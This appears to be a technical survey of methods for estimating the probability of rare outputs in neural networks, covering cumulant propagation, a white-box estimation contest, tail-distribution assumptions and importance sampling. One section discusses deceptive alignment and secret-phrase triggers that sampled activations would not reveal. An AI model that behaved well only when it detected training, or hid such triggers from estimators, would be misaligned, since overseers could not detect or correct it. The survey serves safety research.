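The cancellation fails when neurons appear in pairs. The fourth-order cumulant κ[yᵢ, yᵢ, yⱼ, yⱼ] contains squared weights, which are never negative, so its n terms of size 1/n² add up to about 1/n. This makes it as large as a third-order cumulant. Variances cause the same problem at second order, so truncating the covariance series works for different neurons but not for repeated ones.

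Wu and colleagues make two changes to the naive algorithm. One is to compute power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the outputs. A neuron's output variance, for example, is

Var(g(z)) = E[g(z)²] − E[g(z)]².

Both averages on the right involve a single neuron, and the algorithm can expand g² in the same way as g. If z is Gaussian, this gives the exact variance without a series in powers of the variance. At third order, writing x for the outputs, the corresponding identity is

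κ[xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ] = κ[xᵢ², xⱼ] − 2κ[xᵢ]κ[xᵢ, xⱼ].

The cumulants on the right no longer contain the same neuron twice, so a truncated series is accurate enough for them.

The other change is that when K is odd, the algorithm also tracks the full trace of the cumulants of order K + 1, which is a single number. For K = 1 this is the sum of all the variances, and for K = 3 it is the sum of κ[xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ] over all i and j. One number is enough because the next layer's weights are random and independent of which neurons vary most. Each neuron in that layer combines all the previous neurons using these weights, so its variance depends mainly on the average of their variances.

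Without these two changes, the mean squared error stopped shrinking as the width grew, and the method was no longer competitive with naive sampling on networks of width 256.

### Storing cumulants as factors

At width 256, there are 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are equal by symmetry. The factorised version of the algorithm avoids writing out the highest-order cumulants.

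The factorised algorithm uses the simple structure of the cumulants. If the inputs to an activation function are Gaussian, the leading terms in the third-order cumulant of outputs i, j and k are products of two covariances, such as the covariance of i and j times that of j and k. The n² covariances and the Hermite coefficients therefore determine all n³ of these terms. The algorithm stores arrays with nᴷ⁻¹ entries instead of nᴷ and carries them through every layer. It gives exactly the same estimates as the basic version and, in wide networks, reduces the number of operations by a factor proportional to n.

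The number of operations grows with the square of the depth in the factorised version, but only in proportion to depth in the basic version. The operation counts that Wu and colleagues list for K = 3 at width 256 imply that, with 4 hidden layers, the factorised version needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic version. Beyond about 27 hidden layers, it needs more.

An augmented version tracks more than the trace of the order K + 1 cumulants. It is more accurate but takes more computation, and it can also use the factorised form.

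### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove their results for networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and a growing width n. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the activation functions are polynomials. They aim to estimate the average of each output with a mean squared error of order ε².

| Method | Order of computation for error ε² | Further condition |
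|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | n²/ε² | None |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² | ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | n/ε² | As above, and ε² is at most of order 1/n² |

Naive sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each taking about n² operations. With maximum order K, the algorithm's mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, so it uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². The basic version then takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations and the factorised version about nᴷ. Since K must be a whole number, nᴷ can exceed 1/ε² by a factor of up to n, which gives the bounds in the table for these two versions.

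In the worst case, the basic version is therefore only as fast as sampling, while the factorised version is faster by a factor of n. The error is an average over random weights, so it could be larger for a particular network. The proofs also don't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe they can extend the proofs to general activation functions.

The theorems establish little about the effect of depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then make the error about 8 times larger for K = 3 and 16 times larger for K = 4. The error of naive sampling does not grow with depth.

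### Average outputs at width 256

The experiments used random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues averaged the results over all output neurons and five sets of random weights. They took the true values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs per network, which required far more computation than any method in the comparison.

At width 256, the advantage over naive sampling depended strongly on depth:

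- With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less mean squared error than naive sampling with the same number of operations.
- With 4 hidden layers, they had about 10 to 100 times less.
- With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

The mean squared error of naive sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so sampling would need a thousand times as many runs to match an error a thousand times lower.

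Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly. It reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10 compared with naive sampling. The advantage of cumulant propagation in shallow networks is therefore not just a result of comparing it with inefficient sampling.

With 4 hidden layers, the error fell with width as the theorems predict, roughly as 1/nᴷ in the wider networks, even though the proofs don't cover ReLU. In narrow networks, a higher K sometimes made the estimates worse. The results were similar for GELU and for tanh, an activation function with bounded output.

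These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by actual running time, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise the code for the hardware.

### A rare event in a random network

To test cumulant propagation on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four activation steps, three ReLUs followed by the threshold. Neurons differ in mean and spread, so exceeding 3 was fairly common for some and very rare for others.

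The threshold function jumps from 0 to 1, but the algorithm can still expand it. If the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the leading coefficient is the Gaussian probability

c₀ = Φ((μ − 3)/σ),

and the other coefficients are its derivatives with respect to μ, which are all smooth. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, c₀ is 0.00135 and c₃ is 0.0355. A third cumulant of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.0355/6, or about 0.0006, which raises the estimate by 44%.

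Skewness matters more when the event is rarer. If the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, a third cumulant of 0.1 roughly triples the Gaussian estimate. A third cumulant of −0.1 would subtract about twice the Gaussian probability, making the estimate negative. A truncated series can therefore be badly wrong in the far tail, even if its cumulants are exact.

Wu and colleagues used the factorised algorithm with K = 3 and compared it with naive sampling at a similar amount of computation, N = 5,695 runs. They included three other baselines:

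- **Gaussian extrapolation** is the GLD-like baseline from the previous section, which uses only a sampled mean and variance.
- **Cumulant extrapolation** also measures the third cumulant by sampling, then applies the same series as cumulant propagation to the threshold function.
- **Zero** always gives an estimate of zero.

They grouped the true probabilities into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten. Within each range, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Naive sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000% there, because it usually produces no hits, and a single hit makes the estimate far too high. To reach 30%, it would need about eleven expected hits, which would take more than six million runs.

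Cumulant propagation outperformed all the baselines down to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below 1/N, cumulant extrapolation came second, followed by Gaussian extrapolation, estimating zero, and naive sampling. At small enough probabilities, no method was much better than estimating zero.

Cumulant extrapolation did better than Gaussian extrapolation, so the third cumulant contains useful information about the tail. Cumulant propagation did better still, which means that calculating this cumulant from the weights was more accurate than measuring it. The sampling error of a third cumulant is about √(6/N) for a nearly Gaussian variable with variance 1. For 5,695 runs this is about 0.03, enough to change the estimated probability of a five-sigma event by about two thirds of its Gaussian value.

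The error measure penalizes low estimates less than high ones. An estimate that is a thousand times too low has a relative error of just under 100%, about the same as an estimate of zero, while one that is three times too high has an error of 200%. A method that does slightly better than estimating zero at a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ could therefore still miss the order of magnitude. The result at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ is much stronger, because an error below 30% means the typical estimate was close to the true value.

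The baselines did not include importance sampling, which would be the natural comparison at these probabilities. The event was also simpler than a language model outputting a target token. It required one neuron to exceed a fixed value, whereas a target token's logit has to exceed tens of thousands of other logits.

### The contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announced a 2026 contest, organised with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve on these algorithms. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate every neuron's average output under Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd stressed that entrants could use any method, including sampling. The score combined the mean squared error in the last layer with the share of a fixed computation budget that the program used.

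In the warm-up round, the networks had width 256 and 8 hidden layers. According to the organisers, the best entries appeared to combine the factorised third-order algorithm with learned networks. For Phase 1, the organisers increased the depth to 32 hidden layers. The budget was now 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

Sampling did better at this depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, many of which replaced random inputs with carefully arranged ones. For example, the program in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) runs every network on the same set of points spread evenly over a sphere. Its mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with about 64% of the budget, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷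 for the organisers' naive sampling reference.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) studies why moment propagation does worse than sampling at this size. Pepper and his co-author, the AI model Claude Opus 5, developed a program that propagates means, second moments and some third-order cumulants, and corrects them with small learned networks. In a test on 100 networks, its error was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of operations.

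The series for the mean output was accurate when Pepper supplied the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron, which reduced the error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. But these cumulants were hard to compute from the weights. Tracking all third-order cumulants would have used between 1.4 and 3.4 times the entire budget, so Pepper kept only those of the form κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ], which reduces n³ numbers to n². In the deeper layers, this reduced calculation captured about 50% of the variation in their true values, compared with 93% when he tracked the full set.

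A different entry, by Team Puffi, kept the third-order algorithm but approximated the fourth-order cumulants with at most four patterns per layer. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that this reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with the factorised algorithm at K = 3. It was also more accurate than K = 4 with roughly 1/200 of the compute, but its error was still about eight times that of sampling with well-arranged points. Team Puffi also found that the original algorithm's error grew with depth L as about L^2.7 for K = 3 and L^4.1 for K = 4, close to the L³ and L⁴ that Wu and colleagues had conjectured.

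Combining the two approaches worked better. Team Puffi's main entry ran well-arranged inputs through the network and corrected the result with a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers. The correction reduced the mean squared error by about 18%.

The outcome also depends on how much computation is available. jamesrahenry compared a analytic method that takes little computation with naive sampling at equal computation, on networks of five widths and seven depths. At width 256 and depth 32, the two were about equal when sampling had only about 500 runs. The depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. With more computation, sampling can reduce its error by adding runs, but an analytic method has to track more cumulants, which become computationally demanding and less accurate in deep networks.

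The contest scored average outputs, so it did not test rare events. Naive sampling fails on rare events at any depth once the expected number of hits is far below one, so its success in Phase 1 doesn't directly apply to them. But a calculated tail probability depends on the same cumulants, and the only published tail test of cumulant propagation used networks with four activation steps.

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The organisers planned to rank the final entries on new networks and announce the winners on 15 November. On the public leaderboard in September, the leading entries had mean squared errors of about 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. One program that tracked third-order cumulants and approximated the fourth-order ones reached 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the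 budget. Naive sampling with the whole budget, again about 65,000 runs, would have an error of roughly 10⁻⁶.

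## When distributional assumptions hold in the tails

GLD, QLD, GA-AMLS and moment propagation all make assumptions about the shape of a distribution's tails. The samples and moments they use mostly describe the centre, and two distributions that are nearly identical there can assign very different probabilities to rare events.

### One event under three assumptions

Suppose a researcher knows the exact mean and standard deviation of a logit margin, and the model outputs the target token when the margin is at least five standard deviations above its mean. The table gives the probability of reaching this threshold, as well as lower and higher ones, under three assumptions. The Student-t distribution has 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance as the Gaussian.

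| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student-t | Mean and variance alone (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.038 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.027 |

The last column comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution, the probability of a value z or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²). A margin reaches this limit if it is five standard deviations above its mean on one input in 26 and 0.2 standard deviations below it on the other 25. If we know only the mean and variance, we therefore cannot rule out a margin five standard deviations above its mean on almost 4% of inputs.

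The Student-t and Gaussian tail probabilities are nearly equal at two standard deviations, and the two distributions' cumulative probabilities never differ by more than about four percentage points. But at five standard deviations, the Student-t tail probability is about 2,300 times the Gaussian one. A researcher with 65,536 samples would notice a tail this heavy, because about 43 values would lie beyond five standard deviations, where a Gaussian sample would usually have none.

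Smaller departures are harder to detect. Suppose the margin is Gaussian except on one input in a million, where it is just above the threshold. This raises the probability of the event from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, but about 94% of samples of this size would include none of those inputs.

### Why central limit arguments do not settle it

A logit is a weighted sum of the 512 entries of the last activation, so the central limit theorem might make it approximately Gaussian. Berry–Esseen bounds, the usual error bounds for that theorem, limit the absolute error. The cumulative probabilities of a standardised sum and of a Gaussian differ by at most a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of terms. *Cramér-type moderate deviation of normal approximation for unbounded exchangeable pairs* (2019) explains that controlling the relative error requires a different kind of result.

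For n = 512, 1/√n is about 0.04, which is 150,000 times the Gaussian probability of a five-sigma event. Estimates of zero and 1% would both satisfy an error bound of this size. Reducing 1/√n to 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹⁸ terms.

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, translated 2018), studied the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one. He worked on insurance risk, where he needed to know how large the error of the Gaussian approximation was. From an absolute bound, he could show that the ratio approaches 1 only for deviations of order √(log n). To go further, he required each term X to have a finite average of e^(hX) for all h in some interval around zero. For n independent terms with the same distribution, he then obtained

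P(W > x) / (1 − Φ(x)) ≈ exp(γx³/(6√n) + …).

Here W is the sum, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and γ is the skewness of a single term. The dots stand for smaller terms in higher powers of x.

The Gaussian probability is reliable as long as the exponent is close to zero, which requires x³ to be much smaller than √n, or x to be well below n^(1/6). *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (2026) gives the same boundary for where the cubic term stops being negligible. For n = 512, n^(1/6) is about 2.8. The target tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark have probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, which correspond to 4.3 to 6 standard deviations under a Gaussian, so they all lie beyond this boundary.

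If each summand has a skewness of 1, the cubic term alone multiplies the Gaussian probability by 1.2 at 2.8 standard deviations, 1.8 at 4.3 and 4.9 at 6. The cubic term is zero when the summands are symmetric. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a sum of n random signs, for which the leading correction is exp(−x⁴/(12n)). For 512 signs, this factor is 0.81 at six standard deviations, so the Gaussian estimate is only about 23% too high.

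Terms with heavy tails can violate Cramér's condition. If each of the 512 terms has a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the average of e^(hX) for a term X is infinite for every nonzero h. A single very large term can then push the sum over the threshold. At six standard deviations, this possibility alone makes the probability at least 30 times the Gaussian value, even though the sum's distribution looks close to Gaussian near its center.

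The figure of 2.8 is only a rough guide for a language model. Cramér's result is asymptotic and leaves its constants unspecified, so n^(1/6) is not a sharp cutoff at n = 512. The entries of an activation also contribute unequally to a logit's variance. If entry i contributes variance vᵢ, a rough effective number of terms is (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ². For example, if ten entries each contribute 5% of the variance and the other 502 share the remaining half equally, the effective number is about 39, and its sixth root is about 1.8.

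The entries are also not independent. Liu and colleagues prove a version for bounded terms that each depend on a limited group of others. Let κ be the size of the largest group used in their proof. If the terms are of size 1/√n, the range their theorem covers shrinks at least in proportion to κ^(6/5), so a κ of 10 makes it at least about 16 times narrower. In a neural network, every entry may depend on every other because they all come from the same input. If they do, the theorem provides no useful guarantee.

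### Correcting with a few cumulants

An Edgeworth series corrects the Gaussian probability by adding terms that contain higher cumulants. For a quantity with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ₃, it begins

P(W > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + φ(x)κ₃(x² − 1)/6 + …

Wu and colleagues obtain this same third-cumulant term when they expand a threshold function. Cramér's formula instead puts the correction in an exponent, which makes a large difference far from the mean.

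The sum of 512 independent exponential variables illustrates this. Each variable is never negative and has a long upper tail, with a skewness of 2. The sum's skewness is only 0.088, so it looks almost Gaussian. The table compares estimates of the sum's two tails.

| Estimate | Six standard deviations above the mean | Six standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
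| Edgeworth, third cumulant | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Edgeworth, third and fourth cumulants | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exponent, third cumulant | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent, third and fourth cumulants | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| True probability | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the lower tail, the Edgeworth series gives a negative probability at first order and one about 120 times too high at second order. The true correction is roughly e^(−y), where y = κ₃x³/6 is 3.2 here. The series in effect replaces e^(−y) with 1 − y at first order and adds terms of order y² at second order. These approximations are good when y is small, but at 3.2 it takes many terms to get close. Since y grows with the cube of x, a correction that works at three standard deviations can fail badly at six.

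Liu and colleagues show that, with the correction in the exponent, using the third cumulant extends the reliable range from n^(1/6) to n^(1/4), and adding the fourth extends it to n^(3/10). For n = 512 these limits are 2.8, 4.8 and 6.5 standard deviations, so two extra cumulants would roughly cover the benchmark if the terms were independent and light-tailed. Liu and colleagues caution that calculating a correction does not by itself justify it, because one also has to control the remaining error throughout the wider range.

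One could apply the same correction to sampled logit margins, but the estimated cumulants would be noisy. With 65,536 nearly Gaussian samples, the typical error in the third cumulant changes the estimate at six standard deviations by about 40%, and the typical error in the fourth changes it by a factor of nearly three.

### Outliers in language model activations

Most measurements of extreme activations come from research on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A few very large values make this difficult because the number format has to cover them. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two earlier papers. Tim Dettmers and others (2022) described outlier features, a few activation entries with unusually large values. Mingjie Sun and others (2024) defined massive activations as entries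 with an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same activation.

Chen and colleagues checked 24 models from eight families on 5,000 texts, and 20 of the models met Sun's definition. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in some models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size alone did not explain the differences, and training also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that researchers trained without the usual outliers by choosing a different optimiser. A distribution that fits one model's activations may therefore not fit another's.

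However, an activation can be large without having a heavy tail. Low probability estimation depends on how much an entry varies between inputs, and an entry that is always near 10,000 has a large mean but could have a small variance. Massive activations seem to be mostly of this kind. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), they depend little on the content of the input. When Chen and colleagues repeated their measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts, the maximum typically varied by about 10% at most. If massive activations occurred only on rare inputs, the maximum would have varied much more.

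Massive activations can still matter if they appear at the measured position on some inputs and not on others. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, note that massive activations occur only at certain positions or for certain tokens, such as punctuation marks. Activations recorded at the end of the input could therefore fall into two very different groups, depending on the input's last token. This is probably a greater concern for moment propagation through the middle layers than for methods that use the last layer's activation, since Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of any of the eight models they studied.

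Outlier dimensions are entries of the activation vector that have extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Each model studied had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand entries. In most of the models, they raised the logits of common words such as "the". Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia 12B reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random entries to zero had almost no effect.

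The outlier dimensions push the output towards common words, so the model can output a rare target token only when the other entries outweigh that push. How often this happens depends on the joint distribution of the outlier dimensions and the other entries. QLD and GA-AMLS both make independence assumptions about that distribution.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the inputs to the attention and perceptron blocks of Llama 3 8B look roughly Gaussian in overall shape, while the values inside these blocks look closer to a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. A Laplace variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations with probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the Student-t value. *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted Student-t distributions to activations and found an average of 4.5 degrees of freedom in BLOOM 7B and 5.3 in FLAN-T5.

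These figures are close to the 5 degrees of freedom in GA-AMLS, but they only weakly support that choice. Each fit covers a whole layer, and pooling entries with different variances produces heavy tails even if every entry is Gaussian. Suppose 99% of the entries have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have 10. A pooled value then exceeds five pooled standard deviations about once in 400 draws. *Learning from Students* also scored its fits by the largest gap between cumulative probabilities, which mainly reflects the middle of the distribution.

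### What whitening leaves in place

Whitening subtracts each entry's mean. It also evens out the variances, as Parulekar and Liu confirmed on activations they had not used to compute the whitening transform. Whitening therefore removes both a constant large value and the pooling effect just described.

Whitening the activations does not change the shape of a logit's distribution. Any weighted sum of the raw entries can be written as a weighted sum of the whitened entries plus a constant, with the same value on every input. If a logit, or the difference between two tokens' logits, has a heavy tail before whitening, it has the same tail afterwards.

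Whitening also does not remove the tendency of several coordinates to be extreme on the same inputs. The multivariate Student-t distribution, a standard model of this tendency, divides a Gaussian vector by one shared random number, so when that number is small, every coordinate tends to be large. With 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, any one coordinate exceeds 5 with probability 0.0021. Two independent coordinates would both exceed 5 with probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, but with a shared random number the probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times higher. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in both cases, so whitening would treat both cases the same way.

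### A direct test of tail thickness

Parulekar and Liu tested how GA-AMLS depends on its fitted distribution by changing that distribution's degrees of freedom. They used the two-layer model and three of the input distributions: "hex", "english" and "colon" (the Python text that always ends with a colon). For each input distribution, they took 12 target tokens, ran the method once per token, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low.

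| Degrees of freedom | Share of "hex" tokens underestimated at least 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 0% |
| 5 (the default) | 8% |
| 10 | 50% |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% |

Tail thickness made little difference on "colon" and "english". Replacing the 512 independent coordinates with a multivariate Student-t distribution, again with 5 degrees of freedom, reduced the share on "hex" from 8% to 0% and left it at 0% on the other two.

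With 12 tokens, 8% is one token and 92% is eleven. The difference between the default and a Gaussian is too large to be chance, but the improvement from 8% to 0% is a change in one token. Even zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. A shared tail is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The measure also counts only underestimates. Heavier tails generally raise the estimates, so they could score better on this measure even if they made many estimates much too high. If Parulekar and Liu kept the scale of each coordinate at 1, reducing the degrees of freedom also widened the whole distribution. In the earlier example of an evenly weighted sum of all coordinates, this widening alone would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁹ for a Gaussian to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for 3 degrees of freedom. The test shows that the choice of distribution can determine whether the method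 works on difficult inputs, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the tail itself.

Parulekar and Liu call 5 degrees of freedom a "tuned compromise". "Hex" also contrasts with the other two input distributions, so a tail that suits one kind of input may not suit another, even in the same model.

### Events with a separate mechanism

Some rare outputs may come from a part of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. For example, a model might respond to a secret phrase with a fixed token. On all other inputs, its activations could be identical to those of a model without this mechanism.

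Suppose the phrase appears in one input in a million, and a sample of 65,536 inputs does not include it. The two models then produce the same recorded activations. If they also share an unembedding matrix, any method that uses only the activations and the matrix must give both models the same estimate, even though one outputs the token at least once in a million inputs and the other may do so once in a trillion. No choice of distribution fixes this, because the recorded activations don't show which model produced them.

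Wu and Hilton discuss one such case, deceptive alignment, in which a model uses cues in its input to distinguish training from real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input nonzero probability. To avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident. If inputs that reveal real use have a total probability of 10⁻⁸ under this distribution, a sample of 65,536 would almost certainly contain none. A distribution fitted to activations from that sample would reflect only the good behaviour, unless the mechanism behind the bad behaviour merely combines features that already vary on ordinary inputs.

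Moment propagation uses all the weights, so its calculation includes the mechanism, but low-order moments barely reflect it. For example, a neuron's output might be a standard Gaussian, except that it is 10 on one input in a million. The rare output adds 0.00001 to the mean and 0.0001 to the variance. It adds 0.01 to the fourth moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and 100 to the eighth moment, which is 105 for a Gaussian. The mechanism contributes as much as ordinary inputs only at about the eighth order, and Wu and colleagues tested cumulants only up to the fourth.

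### Checks on a fitted distribution

None of the following checks would reveal a separate mechanism that the sample misses, but they can expose a bad fit.

- Test the method on events that are common enough to count. When Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on such tokens, the loss with a Gaussian was typically about five times as high as with a Student-t distribution under otherwise matched settings.
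- Look at how the error changes with rarity. An estimate that is 20% too high at 10⁻³ and twice too high at 10⁻⁴ will probably be much worse at 10⁻⁹. QLD's overestimates, for instance, grow towards the rarest tokens.
- Lower the bar for the target token itself. The researcher can estimate how often its logit margin exceeds −8, −6 or −4, and compare each estimate with a direct count. This tests the fit in the direction that matters for that token, though only as far out as the samples reach.
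- Count extreme values on samples that the fit did not use. In 65,536 draws, a Gaussian exceeds four standard deviations about twice, while a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance does so about 117 times.
- Measure how much the squared length of the whitened activations varies. At width 512 its mean is 512. Its standard deviation is 32 for a Gaussian and 64 for independent Student-t coordinates with 5 degrees of freedom and variance 1. If these coordinates share a joint tail, it is about 726.
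- Repeat the estimate with several distributions that pass the other checks, including one with a shared tail. If the results range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, that range describes the uncertainty better than the spread between repeated runs of one method.

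## Accuracy compared with importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no assumption about the shape of a tail, because it counts only real inputs that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton (2024) built two importance samplers to compare with the activation methods GLD and QLD, and found that both samplers were more accurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the same samplers with QLD and GA-AMLS, and found that both samplers did far worse. Most of the reversal comes from how each paper scored the estimates.

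### Two importance samplers

Let D(x) be the probability of an input x under the original distribution, and R(x) its probability under another distribution, called the proposal. Then

p = E_(x∼D)[1(M(x) = t)] = E_(x∼R)[(D(x)/R(x)) × 1(M(x) = t)],

where 1(M(x) = t) equals 1 if the model outputs the target token t and 0 otherwise. The sampler draws inputs from R, gives every hit the weight D(x)/R(x), and averages over all samples. The result is right on average as long as R can generate every input that leads to the target token.

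Suppose the model outputs the target token only after one particular sequence of three tokens, each of which has probability 1/1,000 in its position, so the true probability is 10⁻⁹. A proposal that raises each of these token probabilities to 1/2 produces a hit in one sample out of eight, and each hit has weight (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. Using 65,536 samples gives about 8,000 hits and an estimate with a relative error of about 1%.

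The difficulty is finding such a proposal. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes the token probabilities in each one:

Rᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Dᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

The score sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to having token xᵢ in position i. It is a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if that token were there. A lower temperature T moves the proposal further from D, towards high-scoring tokens. The average is taken over inputs from the proposal itself, so the algorithm has to find the scores and the proposal together.

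ITGIS works well if each token contributes to the logit separately. It would not work well for a logit that is high only when the last two input tokens match, an example given by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). No token then raises or lowers the logit by itself, and because ITGIS samples tokens independently, it can make matching pairs common only by favouring a few particular tokens.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) instead scores the whole input by the target's logit M_t(x):

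R(x) ∝ D(x) exp(M_t(x)/T).

This proposal can capture interactions between tokens, but MHIS cannot sample from it directly, so it takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a random position, computes the gradient there, and draws a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient predicts will raise the logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this way of choosing replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. MHIS then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under R. The weight of a hit is Z exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) under D. The sampler has to estimate Z as well, since the formula gives R only up to a constant.

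Both samplers raise the target token's logit, not its margin over the highest other logit. They can therefore use samples on inputs where the target's logit is high but another token's is higher.

An estimate that is right on average can also be far too low in a typical run. Suppose the target token can follow either a row of digits, with probability 10⁻⁹ under D, or a question mark, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁹. The proposal makes the row of digits common but generates the question mark only once in a million samples. About 94% of runs with 65,536 samples never include the question mark, so their estimate is 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the true value. In the other 6%, the question mark usually appears once, and its large weight makes the estimate about 14 times the true value. If the proposal generates neither the digits nor the question mark during a run, the estimate is zero.

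### How the losses treat errors

Squared error is a poor measure for such small numbers. Reporting zero for a probability of 10⁻⁹ would cost 10⁻¹⁸, while a 10% error at 10⁻⁵ would cost a million times more. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability p, and is zero when they are equal. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting p's expected value.

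Parulekar and Liu generalised this to the shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss:

p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. A small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The rarity premium γ, usually zero, gives more weight to rarer tokens. When ε and γ are both zero, the loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, and at α = 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss.

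| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

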